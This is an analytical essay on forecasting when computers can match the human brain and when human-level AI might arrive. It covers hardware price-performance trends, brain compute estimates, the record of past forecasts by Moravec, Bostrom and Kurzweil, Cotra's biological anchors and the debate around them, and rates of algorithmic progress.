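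Optimistic predictions have been no more accurate. Around 2020, imec expected density to roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, but TSMC plans a gain of about a fifth between 2025 and 2028, far below that pace. Singer reports that in 2022 Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, presented a 20-year roadmap that he called even more aggressive than what the industry had achieved in previous decades. Four years later, several of imec's dates had slipped by three years.

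The optimists' argument is weak mainly because it counts a replacement as a success even when the replacement delivers less. When multiple cores replaced faster clocks in the mid-2000s, total computing power kept growing, but single-threaded programs stopped benefiting. imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* accepts that the law, as traditionally interpreted, may be slowing, but argues that new approaches could sustain or surpass the progress it predicted. That is possible for computing power per dollar, because better design has contributed more than density in recent years. However, designers would have to find new savings at least as large as those they have already used up, and nobody has a roadmap for them.

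Price-performance will probably keep improving well beyond 2030, but probably more slowly. Five years of growth at 49% a year would multiply it by 7.3, while the older doubling time of 2.46 years would multiply it by 4.1. TSMC's density plan accounts for a factor of about 1.4 over five years. Better designs, lower margins and AI chips catching up with newer processes could plausibly supply the rest of the 4.1. Reaching 7.3 would require most of them to go well.

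### Which series to use

The rates below are judgements based on the evidence above, and other forecasters could reasonably choose differently:

| Question | Series | Up to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can a fixed budget buy a given speed? | Price-performance | Doubling every 2 to 2.5 years; test 1.7 and 3 | Doubling every 3 to 5 years; test 7 |
| When could the best-funded laboratory build a machine that fast? | Spending × price-performance | Forecast spending separately; check power and memory supply | Price-performance plus economic growth |
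| How much computing can a given power supply run? | Energy efficiency | Doubling every 3 to 4 years | Doubling every 4 to 6 years, up to the CMOS ceiling |
| How fast can a chain of dependent steps run? | Clock speed | Almost no growth | Almost no growth |

Transistor density is not in the table because it doesn't directly answer any of these questions, but it is useful as a warning. If density is doubling every seven to ten years and a forecast assumes that price-performance doubles every 18 months, the forecaster has to explain what will make up the difference in each year of the forecast.

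The first row applies to Moravec's $1,000 computer, and the second to Bostrom's best supercomputers. The most common mistake is to switch between them, for example by applying the growth rate of the largest clusters to the price of a personal computer. A forecaster also has to use the same kind of operation throughout. If the estimate for the brain is in 8-bit operations, the starting point and growth rate should also be based on 8-bit operations.

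A forecast date before 2030 depends little on the last column of the table. Most of its uncertainty comes from the brain estimate and the budget. The slowdown matters a great deal if the estimate of the brain's needs is high. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a fixed budget buys a thousandth of the required speed, a gap of about ten doublings. If speed doubles every 2.5 years, the budget will be enough at the end of 2050. If the doubling time lengthens to five years after 2030, only two doublings happen by the end of 2030, and the other eight take until the end of 2070.

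## Calculating the date and comparing it with what happened

Once a forecaster has chosen a brain estimate, a budget and a growth rate, the doubling-time formula gives a date:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(FLOP/s the brain needs ÷ FLOP/s the budget buys today)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, so $1,000 bought roughly 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The newer GB300 gave 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar, or about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000.

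Suppose matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 11 times what $1,000 buys. Price-performance then has to double 3.5 times, which takes 5.9 years if it doubles every 1.7 years and 8.7 years if it doubles every 2.5. If we count from the start of 2026, a $1,000 computer would match the brain between 2032 and 2035.

### Dates for three budgets

The table repeats the calculation for four estimates of the brain's computing power and three budgets: a $1,000 computer, one data-centre chip and a cluster of 100,000 chips. "Near" means within two years of 2030.

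| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | $1,000 | $26,000 (one chip) | $2.6 billion (100,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed the budget bought at the end of 2025 | 9 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁴ | 2026 (before) | About 2017 (before) | By 2016 (before) |
| 10¹⁵ | 2032 to 2035 (near or after) | About 2022 (before) | By 2016 (before) |
| 10¹⁶ | 2038 to 2043 (after) | 2030 to 2031 (near) | By 2016 (before) |
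| 10¹⁷ | 2043 to 2051 (after) | 2035 to 2040 (after) | By 2016 (before) |

The past dates for one chip are the launch years of the V100 and the H100. For the cluster, $2.6 billion would have bought about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at the P100's price in 2016, although nobody placed such an order. The $1,000 column is somewhat artificial, since nobody sells a small slice of a GB300 and the price excludes the server.

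Therefore, only certain combinations of brain estimate and budget, such as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and one chip, give a date near 2030. A company that can spend billions can already buy enough computing power to meet all four thresholds. The $2.6 billion budget would buy even 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2030 or 2031, and Carlsmith puts the chance that this is too little at less than 10%.

Using the earlier example probabilities for the brain estimates, a $1,000 computer has a 55% chance of being fast enough by 2032 to 2035 and an 80% chance by 2043 to 2051. There is a 55% chance that a single data-centre chip is already fast enough.

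These dates assume that price-performance keeps doubling at the same rate. If the doubling time is 2.5 years until the end of 2030 and five years afterwards, the $1,000 computer reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2038 instead of 2035, 10¹⁶ in about 2055, and 10¹⁷ after 2070. The slowdown hardly affects the early dates, but it adds about 20 years to the last one.

Other choices can be compared by converting them into doublings:

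| Change in the inputs | Doublings added | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate ten times higher | 3.3 | 6 to 8 |
| $1,000 instead of $26,000 | 4.7 | 8 to 12 |
| $1,000 instead of $2.6 billion | 21 | 36 to 53 |
| H100 prices instead of GB300 prices | 1.2 | 2 to 3 |
| 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Program runs at a quarter of peak speed | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Program runs at 1% of peak speed | 6.6 | 11 to 17 |

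The choice of budget can change the date far more than a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, but forecasters usually argue about that estimate.

Manufacturers' specifications can also be misleading. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists the H100 at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives just over 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is about half as much per chip. The higher figure is probably the "sparse" rate, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve a zero. Using it by mistake makes every forecast date too early by the time computing power takes to double.

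### Memory, bandwidth and power

A machine can have enough FLOP/s and still lack the memory to store a brain's knowledge. An artificial neural network stores its knowledge in weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts the human brain's synaptic weights alone at about a petabyte, or 10¹⁵ bytes, assuming 10¹⁵ synapses. Moravec's figure was 10¹⁴ bytes.

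An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes takes 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. They would cost $33 million to $325 million and have a combined speed of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Requiring a byte of fast memory for every synapse therefore adds more than ten doublings to a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

An AI may not need as many weights as the brain has synapses. Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which is 250 to 2,500 times fewer. It can't do everything a person can, so it doesn't show how many weights are enough. The memory requirement is as uncertain as the speed requirement, but the usual forecast includes only the uncertainty about speed.

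The processor also has to read the weights. An H100 can read its entire memory about 40 times a second. In theory, that is more than enough if a typical synapse receives one spike a second and the program reads a weight only when a spike arrives. If the program updates every synapse each millisecond, the number of chips needed to hold the weights would read them about 25 times too slowly.

This problem has grown over time. Zanichelli and colleagues report how fast each part of the hardware has improved over the past 30 years:

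| Quantity | Growth every two years | Doubling time in years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3× | 1.3 | 240× |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes read per second) | 1.6× | 2.9 | 10× |
| Interconnect bandwidth (bytes moved between chips per second) | 1.4× | 4.1 | 5× |

A tenfold shortfall takes about ten years to close if memory bandwidth is the limit, and about 14 if the links between chips are. A forecaster who expects either to be the bottleneck should use its growth rate in the formula. These figures describe hardware in general rather than what a fixed budget can buy, so they are only a rough guide to dates.

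Memory capacity has lagged too. Bostrom relied on the same rule as Moravec, about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. In 2004 the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator had about a quarter of a byte for each operation per second. El Capitan, an American machine that Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, has 0.003 bytes. It is 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator but has only 540 times as much memory.

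The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth doesn't widen with every generation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's top AI chip as rising from about 8 terabytes a second for the B200 to 22 for its successor, Rubin. This 2.75-fold increase is nearly the same as the increase in advertised 4-bit speed. Chip designers can evidently increase memory bandwidth about as fast as arithmetic speed when customers will pay for it.

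These limits can keep brain simulations far below a computer's peak speed. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The part of the machine they used has a peak speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the program sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of it. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, while the network approaches full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

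The 2.4 × 10¹⁶ figure depends on the neuron model and on how fast simulated time passes, so it doesn't measure what the brain needs. Feng and colleagues also saved memory by regenerating synapses from a formula whenever the program needed them. That works for a network whose connections came from a formula, but a brain's synapses also reflect what it has learned, which a computer would have to store.

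According to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), such simulations gain little from faster arithmetic because they do little of it and read memory often, in irregular patterns. Ordinary neural networks suit the hardware much better, because they do large, regular multiplications. For sustained AI work, Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule, a quarter of the B200's advertised sparse rate for 16-bit numbers. The 1% figure is therefore a reason for caution when forecasting brain emulation, but for AI it is more reasonable to divide the advertised rate by two to four.

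An H100 at full load also draws 35 times as much power as a brain, and a 10¹⁷ FLOP/s machine made of H100s would draw 70 kilowatts. At the electricity price Shiller uses, about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100 for a year costs roughly $1,200, which is more than the price of Moravec's whole computer but much less than a salary.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

Several of the old hardware forecasts have now reached their dates, and most did well by their own thresholds:

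| Forecast | Speed and machine | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹², supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1.5 × 10¹² in December 1997 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³, $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | $10,000 of chips reached about 2 × 10¹³ in 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴, $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 | $1,000 of chips reached about 9 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025 |
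| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴, fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Passed by October 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷, fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Passed in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶, $1,000 computer | About 2020 | About 220 times short at the end of 2025 |

Bostrom's forecasts succeeded most clearly. In a postscript dated October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark in 2018. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above that speed in 2016, but fell just short on the benchmark. Both dates fall within Bostrom's range.

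From December 1997 to Summit, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months, midway between the 12 and 18 months Bostrom had assumed. From Summit to El Capitan, it doubled about every 20 months. Bostrom had trusted the trend only until about 2012, so the 10¹⁷ forecast held for longer than he had reason to expect.

With his allowance of up to ten extra years for AI researchers, they would have 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by 2014 to 2018, and the V100 reached that speed on a single chip in 2017. His forecasts about particular machines were less accurate. In 2000 he expected Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second by around 2005, but by then it had reached only about a quarter of that.

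Moravec's 1998 forecast is harder to judge. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, so a $1,000 machine had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. It would have arrived in 2017 at the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or in 2027 at 18 months per doubling. His forecast of "before 2030" allowed for a slowdown, and it was nearly exact when judged by the arithmetic AI chips can do.

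But Moravec counted general-purpose instructions and was writing about home computers. A 16-core processor that runs at 5 gigahertz and completes four instructions per cycle in each core executes 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, about 300 times fewer than he forecast. He also expected the machine to have 100 terabytes of memory, and a home computer with 32 gigabytes has about 3,000 times less. His forecast came true for neural-network arithmetic, the one kind of computing that chip designers specialised in, but home computers are far behind it for everything else.

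Moravec also wrongly expected buyers to wait for cheap machines. Companies instead filled data centres with tens of thousands of expensive chips for AI. He did foresee part of this, imagining that factories would train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results to every robot.

Kurzweil applied a higher brain estimate, 2 × 10¹⁶, to the same $1,000 computer and expected it to match the brain by about 2020. At doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years, it will match that estimate between 2039 and 2045. If he had used the 10¹⁴ he later derived from software for locating sounds, he would have been only about six years early. Moravec and Kurzweil used much the same hardware trend, and their forecasts differed in accuracy mostly because Kurzweil's brain estimate was 200 times higher.

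The successes are evidence that forecasters can extrapolate hardware trends two or three decades ahead with errors of a few years. They don't test the brain estimates, because a computer can reach 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ operations a second on schedule regardless of how much computation the brain performs. No human-level AI appeared in 2005 or 2018, when supercomputers passed Bostrom's two thresholds.

### Brain-equivalents in the chips already sold

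Dividing the speed of the world's AI chips by a brain estimate gives a number of "brain-equivalents". Epoch AI's sales figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to the computing power of about 22 million H100s, or 2.2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. If sales then merely held steady at the level of late 2025, the first nine months of 2026 added another 16 million. The 22 million alone give:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents sold, 2023 to 2025 |
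|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 220 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 22 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 220,000 |
| 10²¹ | 22 |

Two papers from 2026 reach similar totals by other methods. Shiller started with the 3.5 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had sold, scaled this up to cover the rest of the market, and got 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s for 2025. He uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, which gives 13 million brain-equivalents. He calls the total very rough, and it leaves out chips from earlier years.

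Sharma estimated AI computing power from electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. He subtracted cooling and other overheads, assumed that AI accounted for 5 to 30% of the computing, and multiplied by 10¹² operations per joule. This gives 2 × 10²¹ to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a range that includes the 6 × 10²¹ implied by Epoch AI's figures for chip sales up to the end of 2024. The agreement is reassuring because Sharma did not count chips.

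Sharma's conversion into brain-equivalents is less careful. He reports 10⁵ to 10⁷ brain-equivalents for brain estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but dividing his lowest total for computing power by his highest brain estimate gives only about 20,000. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that the world already has tens of millions, more than his own calculation allows.

Sharma and Shiller both warn against treating these numbers as a count of minds. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a rough yardstick and describes his totals as ceilings on physical capacity. Shiller points out that his total assumes every chip runs at peak speed, when many may sit idle or do work unrelated to humanlike AI. Epoch AI counts chips when companies buy them, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

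The choice of unit also matters. Shiller suggests that much of the brain controls the body and handles the details of sensing and movement, so the parts needed for thought might take only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He also considers using an AI model as the unit, and puts Llama 3 405B at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it processes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. But counting two operations per weight for each token, which reproduces his figure for a smaller model, gives 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that rate, the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 could in theory run about 270 million copies.

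Counting by memory gives a much smaller number of brain-equivalents. At 80 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent, the same chips hold about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ bytes. If each brain-equivalent needs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes of fast memory, that is enough for only 1,800 to 18,000.

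## Getting from sufficient hardware to human-level software

By 2018 supercomputers had passed the top of Bostrom's range of estimates for the brain's computing power, but nobody had a human-level program to run on them. Premise 3 is that human-level software follows soon after the hardware, and accepting it requires a reason to expect software to keep pace. Moravec's reason was that AI had stalled while researchers were limited to computers of about 1 MIPS, and revived when their machines got faster.

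### AI on 1-MIPS machines

In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After the early programs disappointed, funding fell and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. According to Moravec, roughly 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990. Researchers then had no need for cheaper machines, so the speed of their computers rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

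He also listed what computer vision needed at each speed:

| MIPS | What a vision program can do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 | Follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row partly undermines his case. Researchers had already written programs that found objects in clutter, but these took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A machine 1,000 times faster would need less than four seconds, so the software existed before the hardware that would make it useful. Slow hardware also stops people from trying most of their ideas. In 1996 the theorem prover EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS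 the same run would have taken almost five years, and probably nobody would have started it.

Moravec's best evidence is chess, because IBM and other companies kept lending chess programmers their fastest machines. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while most of AI stood still. Moravec attributes the rise to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine. That increase is about 23 doublings, so each doubling added at most about 80 points. Comparing chess with the rest of AI is close to a controlled comparison, since the work took place in the same decades and involved many of the same people, but used very different computers. However, chess programs could turn extra speed directly into better play by searching further ahead, and nobody had a comparable method for understanding a story.

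Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, gives an example of what happens without such a method. In 2007 the leading entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged the results of 107 models. Its builders could have trained a single much larger model instead, but nobody yet knew how to get better answers from one. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later made this possible.

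Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive. Further hardware was then useful because these methods already existed. Moravec's claim fits this history well, as long as somebody has a method that keeps improving with more computing power. Forecasters can't use his chart of computer power to predict when someone will have such a method.

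### Running a model and training one

Estimates of the brain's speed in FLOP/s concern the computing power needed to run a finished AI. Developers must first train a neural network by adjusting its weights over an enormous number of examples. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP, while inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs. The distinction hardly mattered for the AI of the 1980s, because a chess program could play as soon as somebody had written it.

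Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about three times as many, because the training program also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A computer can therefore be fast enough to run a human-level AI but far too slow to train one. For example, a model might need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run and 10²⁸ FLOP to train. A single H100 could run it in real time if it had enough memory, but would need 10¹³ seconds, or about 300,000 years, to train it. Training it in three months would take 1.3 million H100s at peak speed.

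The first human-level AI will appear when the best-funded laboratory can afford to train it, so a forecaster should use that laboratory's budget. But Moravec's $1,000 computer may determine how widely people use human-level AI. Once the first system is trained, the chips that trained it can run many copies.

### Thirty years of a brain's computing

The simplest way to estimate training compute from biology is to ask how many operations a brain performs while its owner grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so:

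10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers have already gone well past this. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM, released in 2022. Epoch AI's published estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). How far past depends on the brain estimate:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4 as a multiple | Grok 4 as a multiple |
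|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Training with 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough for human-level AI, at least with the methods of 2022. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the training of current models is at least hundreds of times less efficient than a child's learning, since Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation and still doesn't match an adult at everything. The absence of human-level AI is easier to explain if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because developers reached the corresponding amount of training computation only recently.

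Evolution may explain part of the gap between hardware and human-level software by giving the brain a head start. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, thought that a newborn's brain resembles a network that evolution has already trained. Another replied that the genome is tiny compared with the information in the brain's synapses, so nearly all of what an adult knows must come from experience. Moravec puts the genome at a few billion bits. That is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, but plenty to specify a very good way of learning, which engineers may lack.

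People and language models also learn from different material. One reader estimated that people do better than language models after a few billion tokens' worth of language, at least a hundred times less than the models get. The same reader put a person's sensory input over 30 years at about 10¹⁵ bits, far more data than any language model of the time had seen. Whether children are efficient learners depends on whether one counts all their sensory input or only language.

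### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors", Cotra tried to repair the old argument by asking when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model instead of when computers would match a brain. In the 2021 AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years rather than every 25. This is a demanding standard based on economic effects, and an AI could match people at most tasks for years before the economy grew that fast.

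She used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, to estimate how much training compute such a model would take with the methods of 2020. These are the medians and weights that Epoch AI reports:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes by the age of 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
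| Genome | The network has as many weights as the genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low. The lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple product above, probably because she thought that engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. She also noticed that a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that DeepMind's 2019 program AlphaStar had used enough computation to be transformative, though it wasn't.

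For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The anchor is meant as a rough limit on how much blind search could be necessary, not as a description of how anyone would build an AI.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. An "effective horizon" is the amount of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait months. In simplified form:

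training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

Readers of the 2022 post cite the report's median as 22 trillion examples. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with an effective horizon of one second, and 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP with a horizon of a million seconds, or 12 days. Cotra's figures are somewhat higher, partly because she assumed that an AI would need about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it can change the estimate by a factor of a billion.

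She then estimated when somebody could pay for all this. She assumed that:

- better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years;
- the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces her median. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 38 doublings above that. If better methods and lower prices each double what a dollar achieves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, effective compute doubles every 0.77 years. It would then reach the anchor in 29 years, around 2049. Her full calculation gave a median of 2052, with an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

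Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, a change also reported by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and AI had advanced faster than she expected.

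### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no calculation of this kind can predict when human-level AI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Hardware charts cover only the first. The brain gives a single data point on the third, because evolution produced it without any knowledge of how to build minds.

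He compared it with forecasting from power consumption. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we can see that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He thought a comparison of operations was no more useful, and that people take it more seriously only because they don't know how a brain or a future AI uses its operations. He expected whoever builds human-level AI to do it in a way Cotra hadn't imagined, without training a brain-sized network for trillions of steps.

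Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's model was never supposed to identify how transformative AI would be built. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that by the time a laboratory can afford one expensive way to build it, somebody will probably have built it, in that way or a cheaper one. A new method would make the date earlier, so the estimate is a soft upper bound.

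The upper bound holds only if the expensive method works, and Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether it would. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that the exact design of the GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at around the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work, given decades to refine it. Events so far favour Karnofsky, since later language models are far better than GPT-4. But their developers also changed how they train and run the models, so Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact design hasn't been tested on its own.

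The evolution anchor is a less reliable upper bound than it seems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that it includes the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating that environment too, which could take far more computation.

Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters settle on whatever date sounds reasonable. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict strong AI 30 years ahead, as Cotra did in 2020 when she rounded her result to 2050. Karnofsky denied that past forecasts fit the rule closely. His own median forecast was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which he thought impressive compared with the common view that no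 such AI was coming. This standard is generous, because any forecast within a few decades of the truth would meet it.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when Scott Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the date. Companies did build the giant data centres, and AI did improve steadily with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. He found that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same median.

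*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, called this a poor defence. It argues that if an economist's forecast gave a 10% chance to the return of Christ and 10% to a visit from generous aliens, a prime minister would wonder about the other 80%, even if told that the two cancel out. The reply accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work when their errors are small and random. Five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically give a result wrong by less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, its error can be of any size, and averaging several such estimates doesn't help.

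I think the reply is right about the method but too confident in declaring Yudkowsky the winner, since he gave few numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Neither that date nor Cotra's has arrived.

### How fast better methods lower the requirement

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model, and her estimate of it turned out to be her largest error.

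Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

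Estimates of the rate still differ widely. The table shows what each would do by 2026 to two of Cotra's anchors, which she set for the methods of 2020:

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Lifetime anchor in 2026 (FLOP) | Medium-horizon anchor in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace (2013), slow end of six fields | 36 months | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10³³ |
| Cotra (2020) | 30 months | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³³ |
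| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 16 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| Figure a reader quoted to Cotra in 2022 | 12 months | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³² |
| Epoch AI's data, in the 2026 retrospective | 7.6 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10³¹ |

After six years, the results of the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about 180. A model trained in 2026 with as much compute as Grok 4 would pass the lifetime anchor on any of the bottom three rows but fall several times short of it on the top two.

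The last row comes from a 2025 review by John Crox, which Astral Codex Ten relies on. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and that methods had become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth implied by Cotra's assumptions. The 38 doublings from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor take 21 years at Cotra's rate, ending in about 2041, and 11 years at Crox's, ending in about 2031. Crox also put the new rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which adds AI's own contribution to research, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

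Alexander attributes the error to progress looking slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and much faster at the frontier. That is plausible, but as Cotra cautions, a rate measured on tasks that models can already do may not hold for tasks that no model can do. The fast rate also depends on training compute continuing to grow 3.6-fold a year, which spending can't support indefinitely.

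Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally to using any steady rate. If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of 64 in 15 years, so the methods of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 when given 64 times the compute. They couldn't have, because researchers in 2006 couldn't get networks with many layers to train properly, and extra compute would have been wasted. The comparison makes little sense even at a threefold gain each year, which compounds to a factor of 14 million over 15 years. A steady rate describes improvements to a method that already works but leaves out the discovery of that method.

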